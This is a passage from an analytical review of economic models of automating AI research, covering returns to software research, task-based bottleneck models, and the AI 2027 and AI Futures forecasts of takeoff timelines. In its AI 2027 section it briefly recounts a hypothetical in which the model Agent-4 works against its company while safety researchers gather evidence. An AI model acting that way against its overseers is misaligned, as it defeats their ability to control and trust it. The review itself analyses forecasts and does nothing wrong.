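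Headcount is also a doubtful measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field, so their estimate of r depends on where they drew the field's boundary. If a neighboring field contributed ideas and grew faster than the one they counted, research effort grew faster than the headcount and the true r is lower than their estimate. If the people who joined later were less able on average, effort grew more slowly than the headcount and the true r is higher.

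Tadepalli's objection that many mediocre researchers can't replace one outstanding one also applies here. If quality matters more than numbers, a more capable AI model adds more to research than its gain in efficiency implies, which Chan and colleagues list as one reason the estimates of r could be too low. But the objection also weakens the estimate of 20 million AI researchers, which counts each copy as if it did the work of a top expert. AI workers who fall short of the best people might do little to speed up research at first, however many a lab could run. The models start when AI can already do everything, so they leave out this problem and can't show how long a lab would still need its best people before then.

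Most estimates of r also leave out the improvements that labs make to a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such improvement often helped as much as using five times the training compute. Including these gains would raise measured progress, but it would also add the research effort behind them, so the effect on r depends on how large that effort was.

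Finally, economists have tested these equations on research that grew slowly, by a few percent a year. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, while AI labor could do so in months or years after full automation. Some problems have to be solved one after another, so extra workers do little to speed them up. Eth and Davidson defend the link between cumulative effort and progress by comparing it with transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell steadily for decades as total production grew. This partly supports the shape of the curve, but production differs from research, and neither industry grew nearly as fast as AI research would in an intelligence explosion.

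New measurements could narrow the range of estimates for r. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and testing how much of past software progress came from better data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers.

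## Task-based models: researchers as a lasting bottleneck

Economists use task-based models to study the period before AI can do all AI research. These models divide research into many complementary tasks, such as writing code, monitoring a training run and choosing the next experiment.

Economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) shows that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it can do, its productivity at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest. In his model, a lab with a fixed budget uses AI for a task only if AI produces more per dollar than a person would. Suppose σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5 and AI does half the tasks 100 times as cost-effectively as people. The lab still spends 91% of its budget on people, because their half of the work is now the scarce half. Making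 AI another 1% more productive at the same tasks speeds up progress by only about 0.09%. In this model, AI can't keep accelerating research unless it also takes over new tasks.

### The ceiling that people set

In Benjamin Jones's model, a lab can hire more people by spending less on AI. Tadepalli's model instead fixes the number of researchers, L, and the stock of chips, so AI labor grows only when software becomes more efficient. The share of tasks that is automated, a, rises as AI improves but never reaches 100%.

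The lab divides its people and AI workers among the tasks so as to get the most research, R. If it has plenty of AI labor, M, all its people work on tasks that AI can't do, and the result is

R = [a^(1/σ) × M^ρ + (1 − a)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is a CES function whose weights shift from people to AI as the automated share grows. As M becomes unlimited, the first term shrinks to nothing and leaves a ceiling on research:

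highest possible R = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli found no direct estimate of this σ, so he borrowed 0.61 from Epoch AI's GATE model. At that value, the ceiling is about 5.9L when AI can do half the tasks, so the lab can do at most as much research as 5.9 times as many people could without AI. The researchers can all work on the other half, which doubles the number of people on each task. Unlimited automated work partly substitutes for theirs, which raises research almost threefold again. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 366L.

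The table applies the formula to labs with different amounts of AI labor. All amounts are multiples of L.

| Automated share | Research with AI labor of 10 | Research with AI labor of 100 | Research with AI labor of 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

At 50% automation, a hundredfold increase in AI labor adds only about a third to research. At 99%, the lab is far below its ceiling and is limited by AI labor rather than human researchers. With only 10L of AI labor, going from 90% to 99% automation adds almost nothing to research, because the same AI workers must cover more tasks and some people return to helping with tasks that AI can already do.

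The ceiling is proportional to L, so a lab close to it could nearly double its research by doubling its staff. The ceiling also depends heavily on σ. Tadepalli considers values of σ from 0 to 0.83, which at 90% automation give ceilings from 10L to about 760,000L.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli keeps the usual equation for progress, in which λ stands for duplicated work and β for ideas becoming harder to find, but A now measures the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, AI labor rises by η (eta) percent and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ (mu) percent. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if both of these numbers are above 1:

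efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI workers. The capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles.

Fast progress in efficiency can't make up for slow progress in automation, or the reverse. If automation lags, growth slows as the lab reaches the ceiling, however many AI workers it has. If efficiency lags, the lab has too few AI workers for the tasks they could do, and research can never exceed L + M.

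The tasks that AI can't do therefore need not prevent an explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the whole economy, where software, hardware and other research fields speed each other up. In its model, bottlenecks don't stop explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

### Estimating the two returns

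To estimate both returns, Tadepalli compared recent AI progress with the growth of research effort. He measured effort by staff numbers at leading labs, because AI did little of the research in the years he studied. Those numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For efficiency, he combined four estimates that differ by a factor of more than ten. He gave half the weight to a study of how quickly running costs fell for open models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The combined estimates imply that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than staff numbers. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, the estimate of r given earlier.

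Tadepalli measured capability using time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. He assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. He used the human completion times for METR's tasks to estimate how working hours are divided between short and long tasks, and calculated that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

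Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. The estimated capability returns are 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in another 7%. He warns against reading 49% as a probability, since the data are noisy and come from the past. The median of the capability returns in these draws is only 2.01, because much of the range he allows for σ and the spread of task lengths is less favorable than his best guesses.

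The capability estimate depends on few long tasks. Only 15 of the timed tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. If Tadepalli had used all tasks above one hour to estimate the spread, each doubling of the time horizon would automate only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns would be about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks. Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since choosing the next project may take only an afternoon but still need an experienced researcher.

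A larger gap is that the model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for either would stop an explosion. Tadepalli mentions another measure of research effort that includes experiment compute and grows about 3.2-fold a year. With that measure, the efficiency returns would fall to 0.8 and an explosion would not occur. The model also counts AI with better research taste than any person only as an efficiency gain, and it doesn't apply to a world where AI does all the research.

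### How long people remain the limit

Under Tadepalli's best guesses, the human ceiling rises much faster than AI labor. The next table shows a hypothetical lab that starts with half its tasks automated and AI labor of 10L. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles its AI labor and, under those guesses, cuts the human-only share of its tasks by a factor of about 2.4.

| Doublings of efficiency | Human-only share of tasks | AI labor | Human ceiling | Research |
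|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10L | 5.9L | 4.3L |
| 1 | 21% | 20L | 55L | 15L |
| 2 | 9% | 40L | 520L | 37L |
| 3 | 4% | 80L | 4,800L | 78L |

At the start, research is less than half of the 11L the lab could reach if people and AI workers could do each other's jobs. After three doublings, it is 78L out of a possible 81L, so the tasks that only people can do hardly slow it down. Three doublings would take a little over two years if efficiency kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

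People can stop being the bottleneck in research even though AI never takes over every task. In Tadepalli's model, they remain the bottleneck in the long run only if capability returns are lower than efficiency returns, which happens in 20% of his draws.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving an algorithm to picking apples. Each apple is a possible improvement, and nobody can pick it twice. People can reach the whole tree, while AI agents find the low apples more cheaply but can't reach the high ones. If agents can reach a share h of the apples, then

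share of apples left = h × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) × e^(−px)

Here x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and p and q are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Suppose agents can reach only half the apples but find them ten times as fast per dollar as people. Suppose also that the lab would leave 37% of the apples on the tree if it spent its whole budget on people. Spending the same budget on agents would leave 50%. The best split, 78% on people and 22% on agents, would leave 25%.

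If its budget doubles, the lab should still spend the same amount on agents and all of the extra money on people. Human labor therefore grows with the budget, until better agents arrive and the lab sends them up the tree first. But agents don't make people more productive in this model. People still find the same proportion of the remaining apples per dollar, whereas in Tadepalli's model researchers gain from having fewer tasks to cover.

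To study self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty let each new generation of agents reach higher as the total number of apples picked rises. In each generation, agents pick everything within reach, and people pick a constant fraction of the apples that only they can reach. With the human contribution held fixed, progress sustains itself only if enough improvements lie just above the agents' current reach that picking them raises the next generation's reach by more than the previous increase.

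Their evidence comes mainly from work on small language models. In a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, two of the improvements made with AI help each cut training time by about 1%, while a new training method that people developed cut it by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that by March 2026 agents could improve an algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month, and that running the same agent again added much less. Later agents may achieve considerably larger improvements, so the limit Cunningham and Shetty describe matters more than these numbers.

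Tadepalli points out that this model treats AI labor as abundant, so it doesn't account for whether a lab has enough chips to run its agents. It also leaves out AI that helps people with their own work, which Cunningham and Shetty expect to matter less in the long run than agents working alone.

### Human labor in the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues also hold human labor fixed when they test whether the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research could sustain itself. A shortage of people can weaken the loop if AI helps with only some parts of research, for example because it lacks research taste. Shortages of data, or of chips for experiments, training or running AI workers, could have the same effect.

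They measure AI capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Gaining one point takes about 15% more software efficiency. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so a lab needs roughly 15% more research effort for each additional point. Progress can therefore accelerate by itself only if each new point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that this gain is rising.

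This test holds human labor fixed, but in the data behind it, staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year, and the authors assume that experiment compute also tripled. They leave out the growth of AI labor because they don't know how much labs spend on it. That omission may now matter, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labor already makes up much of the research effort, labs are putting in more effort than the authors count for the same progress, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

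Even acceleration that passes the test could be temporary. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would double overall efficiency, but further gains would then depend on people improving the other one.

In a research note from METR (2026), two of the authors describe the estimates as very loose and as a first draft. They don't find overwhelming evidence that shortages of data, chips or experiments would stop an acceleration, and they can't rule out a long and rapid one. Chan and colleagues also think that the gains haven't reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close.

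### A forecast with a growing human workforce

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, gives people a permanent role and still forecasts very fast progress. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model that it simplifies. Kwa's equation for software progress is

rate of improvement in S = (L/(1 − a))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

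S is software efficiency and C is compute. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much labor and compute matter.

In Kwa's model, people work only on tasks that AI can't do. Kwa assumes that tasks can't substitute for each other at all, so the labor term, L/(1 − a), is Tadepalli's ceiling at σ = 0. It equals 2L at 50% automation and 100L at 99%. The lab is always at this ceiling because Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks much faster than people do theirs.

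Labor accounts for only 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labor and compute. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, 100 times as much effective labor makes software improve only about 2.6 times as fast, so growing compute contributes more to research output than labor does.

In Kwa's model, unlike Tadepalli's, the number of human researchers grows. It doubles every year until 2029 and then rises by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. AI can do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and this share approaches 100% without reaching it. The median forecast passes 99% in late 2032, or in mid-2032 according to another passage in the same note. By then, labs would employ more than ten times as many researchers as at the start of 2026, although AI would be doing almost all the tasks.

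Kwa set this workforce growth by hand, so it isn't a prediction of what labs would choose to do. He wrote the model in about 15 hours and calls its parameter values educated guesses. The date of 99% automation depends most on how quickly software gets harder to improve and how much more effective compute AI needs to take over additional tasks. Changing the weight on labor has only a modest effect on the date, because labor and compute both grow quickly in the model.

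## AI 2027: researchers as managers of AI workers

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The scenario runs from mid-2025 to late 2027, when the company's AI becomes superintelligent. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but its median estimates were somewhat later.

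In the AI 2027 story, OpenBrain's researchers manage teams of AI workers until they can no longer keep up. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses human researchers as a baseline. It estimates how long people would need to get from one AI milestone to the next without AI's help, and then how much faster AI would make the work.

### Measuring takeoff in years of human work

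The forecast starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assumes training compute stays fixed. In the table, bracketed ranges are 80% intervals, and the last column shows the median from a simulation.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The research coding of the company's best engineers, 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of none | 0.3 years |
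| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all AI research | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best person | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1 million) | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best person | 2,000 | – | – |

The human-only column estimates how long each step would take without AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that if OpenBrain built a superhuman coder but banned its staff from using it for research, the same people with the same chips would need about four years to invent the next system. The three steps add up to 118 years of human-only work, yet the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, only 13 months after the superhuman coder.

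The progress multiplier compares OpenBrain's pace with that of the human workforce it would have had if hiring had followed its earlier trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoided using the actual workforce because the multiplier would then jump if a company laid off its obsolete researchers, even though its AI was no better. As a result, the forecast dates don't depend on whether OpenBrain hires, freezes hiring or lays people off.

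### From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at four years by considering what a superhuman coder might lack. They give a 15% chance that it would already be a superhuman AI researcher, and a 25% chance that it would only need new training environments, which would use no more compute and take people about two years to build. They give a 30% chance that the missing skills would take much more compute to train, and a 30% chance that those skills would require a scientific advance. They guess that either would take about five years.

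The multiplier of 5 is for a lab where AI does the coding about 100 times faster while people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that with coding this fast, a lab could concentrate its chips on its most valuable project (a speed-up of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs and stop failing runs early (1.2 to 2), and design more elaborate experiments (1.1 to 1.5). Identical AI workers would share blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth. Together these factors give 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5.

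For the superhuman AI researcher, the same method gave a speedup of 417 times, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high. They used surveys instead. If everyone at a lab worked 30 times faster on the same chips, each person would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. From informal polls of researchers, they guessed that this would cut the pace to about 22% of what it would otherwise be, so progress would be about 7 times faster. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, then roughly halved the result to account for shared blind spots. This gave 26, and a different survey gave 24. It is a little worrying that the method behind the previous milestone's estimate of 5 failed so badly here, and they count this as a reason why 5 could be too high.

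Dividing four years by 5 gives almost ten months, but in the simulation the multiplier grows exponentially to 25 along the way.

| Year of human-only work | Progress multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 to 7.5 | 2.0 months |
| Second | 7.5 to 11.2 | 1.3 months |
| Third | 11.2 to 16.7 | 0.9 months |
| Fourth | 16.7 to 25 | 0.6 months |
| Total | | 4.8 months |

The 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to about four months, so the superhuman AI researcher arrives in July 2027. If the human-only time were ten years, the step would take a year. Four professional forecasters whom the group consulted gave a longer combined median of about six and a half months.

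In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland told Filan that it makes sense to apply a multiplier to the years humans alone would need. He reasoned that AI and people face the same research problems at the same stage, so the human-only estimate already allows for ideas getting harder to find.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a formula to get the 19 years for the next step. They assume that AI reaches the level of OpenBrain's median researcher after about ten years' worth of research and the best researcher's level after another five, so total research grows by half, from 10 to 15. They define the superintelligent AI researcher as twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median. The total therefore has to grow by half twice more, to about 34, which is 19 more years' worth. If going from the median to the best level took ten years' worth instead of five,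 the formula would give 60.

These numbers imply that r, the returns to software research, is about 4, more than twice the central estimates from historical data on AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the higher figure by arguing that the usual estimates measure how much less compute new methods need to match old results, and so miss abilities that old methods could not have reached with any amount of compute.

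### OpenBrain's staff

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI assistants make OpenBrain's software progress 50% faster in early 2026. By January 2027, the Agent-2 model triples the pace. It is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Every researcher at the company becomes the manager of an AI team. OpenBrain also spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks, so that its models can learn from the recordings.

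In March 2027, Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times faster. The engineers no longer code, but OpenBrain keeps them because it needs their skills to manage the AI teams. Progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because more coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of research don't speed up as much.

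In May, the government requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathize with AI safety. With so much of the work automated, losing them is "only somewhat costly". By June, most employees can't usefully contribute, and some slow down their AI teams by micromanaging them. The best researchers no longer code but still contribute research taste and planning, although the AI has often already tested their ideas. They work longer and longer hours, in shifts, because they know their work will matter for only a few more months.

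Even so, research would slow by 50% if OpenBrain removed its people in June. Progress at this point is ten times as fast as it would be without AI, so people working with AI add about five times as much progress as the whole workforce would make without it. Nearly all of this must come from the few who still contribute. The best researchers are therefore worth more to OpenBrain in June than ever before, though they stop mattering to its research soon afterwards.

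In July 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, hiring of new programmers "has nearly stopped" across the wider technology industry. OpenBrain has just released a cheaper model that outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee, but the scenario doesn't mention the company's own hiring at this point. Outside OpenBrain in late 2026, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, but people who can manage teams of AI workers earn a great deal.

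By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed, and each is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the work, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the staff to a company's board of directors. People still have authority. Safety researchers gather evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a leaked memo about it causes a political crisis. In October, after employees protest, the White House drops a plan to replace the chief executive.

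### What is calculated and what is judgement

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the calendar times and the 19 years, but the multipliers come from a mix of calculation, small surveys and guesses. For example, the factor of 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher relies on a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The human-only times have the weakest support. Lifland told Filan that they were rougher than the multipliers, partly because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. The simulation also treats the multipliers as certain, which makes its ranges too narrow.

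In December 2025, the group added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and released a successor, the AI Futures Model.

The story follows the calculations only loosely. According to Lifland, the takeoff forecast helped decide how far apart the milestones should be, but the group made it late, when changing the scenario's dates would have been a lot of work. Agent-3 speeds up progress fourfold in the story and fivefold in the forecast, Agent-4 speeds it up about 50-fold rather than 25-fold, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027 rather than April 2028.

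AI 2027's claims that most employees would stop being useful in June and that removing them all would halve the pace are narrative judgements, not calculated results. The order of events has more support. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master coding before research taste because code is easier to check and there is more of it to train on. If they are right, people who choose experiments will stay useful longer than people who write code, but how much longer depends mostly on the four-year guess.

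### The objection from Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can speed up when some of its steps stay slow. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can't become more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does everything else. With a multiplier of 25, at most 4% of the work can therefore continue at human speed. The limit is 0.4% at a multiplier of 250 and 0.05% at 2,000.

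One critic of the scenario imagines that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI greatly speeds up 190 of them but barely speeds up the other ten, at least 1% of the work stays slow, so research can be at most 100 times as fast. The scenario's multipliers of 250 and 2,000 would then be impossible.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can speed up progress by choosing better experiments as well as by working faster. Suppose an AI is no faster than people at running experiments, which take up half of researchers' time. If the experiments it chooses are three times as valuable, the lab makes three times as much progress with the same amount of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to become far better than people at choosing experiments, and think that AI-generated data will reduce the need to collect data from people.

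This is a good answer for AI with better research taste than any human, but not for the months before such AI exists. Between March and June 2027, OpenBrain's AI codes superbly but still depends on people for research taste, so the human steps do limit the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this for the superhuman coder, estimating that coding 100 times faster would make research only five times faster.

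Another defense of the scenario rests on its milestone definitions. It defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that does the best human researcher's whole job 30 times faster, so no important part of the job is left at human speed. One of the scenario's authors added that the AI could still be slightly worse at a few activities.

The critic largely accepted this but argued that it moves the problem to the human-only times, so that the slowest human steps delay the milestone instead of limiting the speed after it. Building better models also involves collecting data, maintaining large computer systems and testing for safety, and some of that work is far from what a machine learning researcher usually does. If a superhuman AI researcher has to do all of it, four years of human work may be much too little to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Another participant in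 the same discussion thought the multipliers were too high but the human-only times somewhat too long, and expected a slower takeoff overall.

### Progress compared with the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace, but that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed. The table shows some of the results.

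| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% figure by averaging over categories of prediction, because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about compute. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%.

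The progress multiplier, which matters most for researchers, was behind the scenario's schedule, in which it reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that in METR's randomized trial, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median twofold speed-up in coding, but research as a whole speeds up much less because experiments still need compute.

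The AI Futures Project said in a comment that its original estimate of the multiplier for early 2025 was too high because the METR trial hadn't come out yet. Its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. According to a comment from the graders' side on the blog Second Thoughts, the multiplier's poor score mostly reflects this correction rather than how quickly the multiplier has been growing. The commenter also noted that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

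In the scenario, takeoff begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, at the end of 2027, and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly, which moves takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In this forecast, labs that add researchers more slowly take longer to reach full automation.

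Their personal forecasts put the start of takeoff later still. In the interview with Filan in early 2026, Lifland said Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace all human coders was 2029. His own was 2032, though he thought recent progress might make both dates earlier. He expected superintelligence about two years after coding automation, with a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more.

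In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers manage AI teams for about eight months, from January to September 2027. The adjusted forecast has a two-year takeoff, and if this stage lengthened in proportion, it would last about 16 months.

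## The AI Futures Model: coders replaced first, research judgement later

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the separate calculations behind AI 2027 with a single set of equations. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both the years before AI can do all of a lab's coding and the takeoff that follows. In the model, people contribute both coding and research taste. In most of the group's simulations, AI takes over the coding first and matches the best researchers' taste later.

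### From coders to software progress

The model divides coding into many tasks. Within each task, AI labor adds to human labor, so AI can completely replace people in that task. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.33 (ρ = −2), so a lab with unlimited routine code still has to wait for the difficult parts.

The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and AI keeps getting more efficient at each task after taking it over. The share reaches 100% in this model, unlike in Tadepalli's and Kwa's, because the AI Futures Project thinks it unrealistic that people would always be better than AI at some important coding tasks.

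The next step allows for duplicated work. The model raises total coding labor to the power of 0.5, so four times as many coders achieve only as much as the original team working twice as fast. This gives N, the serial coding labor, which then combines with experiment compute, C:

experiment throughput = [α × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = −0.155

Throughput is the amount of experimental work the lab gets done, and α is the weight on compute. The exponent 0.65 means that doubling the chips counts as about 1.6 times as much compute. With σ at about 0.87, labor and compute are only slightly complementary. METR's (2026) analysis of how AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers describes this as similar to the Cobb-Douglas form, where σ equals 1 and the inputs multiply. The difference matters in extreme cases, because unlimited coding labor would give unlimited throughput at σ = 1 but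 limited throughput at 0.87.

The last two steps bring in research taste, T, and software efficiency, A:

research effort = T × experiment throughput

growth rate of A = research effort × A^(−β)

Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more coding tasks and improves its taste.

The next table follows a hypothetical lab through these steps. The number of coders, the experiment compute and the lab's research taste stay fixed, and AI labor is abundant on every task that AI can do. The table assumes that unlimited coding labor would make research 20 times faster, which is about the geometric mean of the ends of the modelers' 90% interval, 2 and 201 times.

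| Share of coding tasks AI can do | Coding labor | Serial coding labor | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 32 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 32 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited coding labor | – | – | 20 |

In the AI Futures Model, a thousandfold increase in coding labor makes research less than three times as fast, and the modelers' interval gives a range of 1.3 to 5.5 times. Research taste multiplies the whole result, so doubling it doubles the pace of research. Doubling the pace by adding coding labor would take about 60 times as much of it.

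A formula fitted to guesses about moderate changes may well not hold when coding labor grows a thousandfold, especially if AI researchers learn to get by with smaller experiments. One reviewer of the model also noted that much of the code AI writes has little value, and that AI may add new low-value tasks instead of replacing people on existing ones. The equations leave this out, so the share of a lab's code written by AI is weak evidence of where the lab stands on the curve.

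### What the milestones mean for a lab's staff

An automated coder is an AI system that can do all of a lab's coding. The modelers imagine removing every human coder from today's lab. To qualify, the AI system must keep research going as fast as human coders would without AI, using no more than 5% of the lab's compute. This standard is much lower than the one AI 2027 set for its superhuman coder.

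The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates the automated coder milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company at that point wouldn't necessarily gain by laying them off.

A company is indifferent between the two choices when AI alone codes as much as the engineers alone. The AI Futures Project puts coding uplift at that point at 32 in the median case, meaning that engineers with AI get about 32 times as much done as they would without it. Engineers can be this valuable because they concentrate on the few tasks where AI is still slow. If the lab in the table fired them then, its coding labor would fall from 32 to 1 and its research would slow by more than 40%. Coders become dispensable only later, as AI gets better at those last tasks.

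A superhuman AI researcher must be an automated coder that can also choose and interpret experiments as well as a lab staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher, using 1% of the lab's compute. The milestone of the same name in AI 2027 was again more demanding. The AI Futures Project describes the new milestone as making all human researchers obsolete. Here the equations match the description, because AI replaces each researcher whose taste it surpasses, and no human researchers remain once it matches the best one.

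The equations leave out any gain from people and AI choosing experiments together, as the modelers acknowledge. If such a gain exists, researchers would stay useful for longer than the model implies, as coders do.

Taste may also improve sooner than you would expect from the names of the stages. With Kokotajlo's December settings, AI has the taste of a median researcher at an AI company by the time it speeds up serial coding tenfold. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, another of the modelers, cited early results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste. In these results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was on a par with "expert humans" on tasks with checkable answers. Most research decisions are harder to check, so this is weak evidence about taste in general, but it casts some doubt on the idea that a lab will automate its coders well before its researchers.

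### The projected workforce

The model uses projections of human labor and compute that the AI Futures Project made in advance. The project assumed that both would grow more slowly at the leading AI company than in its AI 2027 forecast, and it lists limits on recruiting, chip production, investment and energy among the reasons growth might slow. Workforce growth in the model therefore slows because people are hard to find, rather than because AI has made them unnecessary.

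In the projection, a company doesn't cut its coding staff when AI takes over their tasks, or hire faster when an extra engineer becomes more valuable. The shares of compute that go to training, experiments and AI coders are also fixed. One modeler said the group had given low priority to having the company divide its chips in the most productive way, and bet that the last chip given to AI coders doesn't add the same amount to progress as the last one given to experiments. A company that could move money freely would shift spending, including between chips and people, until the last dollar spent on each added the same amount to progress.

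In the model, slower hiring has a small direct effect on the pace of research. Before any automation, doubling the number of coders at a lab like the one in the table would speed up research by 13%, and adding 20% more coders would speed it up by about 3%. Doubling experiment compute would speed it up by 32%. The number of researchers who choose experiments doesn't affect the pace, because the model uses their average taste. Hiring more of them helps only if the new people have better taste than the current average.

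The workforce projection is also old. In August 2026, Halstead called both input series "somewhat rough" and said the group hadn't updated them since December. He had become more optimistic about spending on AI infrastructure since then, so the December projections probably understate compute. The team hasn't said whether they also understate hiring.

### Why full coding automation moved three to five years later

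With median settings, AI 2027's time-horizon model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grow faster than exponentially, or in September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The new model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the gap of about five years between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
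| Compute and the human workforce grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Software progress also depends on experiment compute | about 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |

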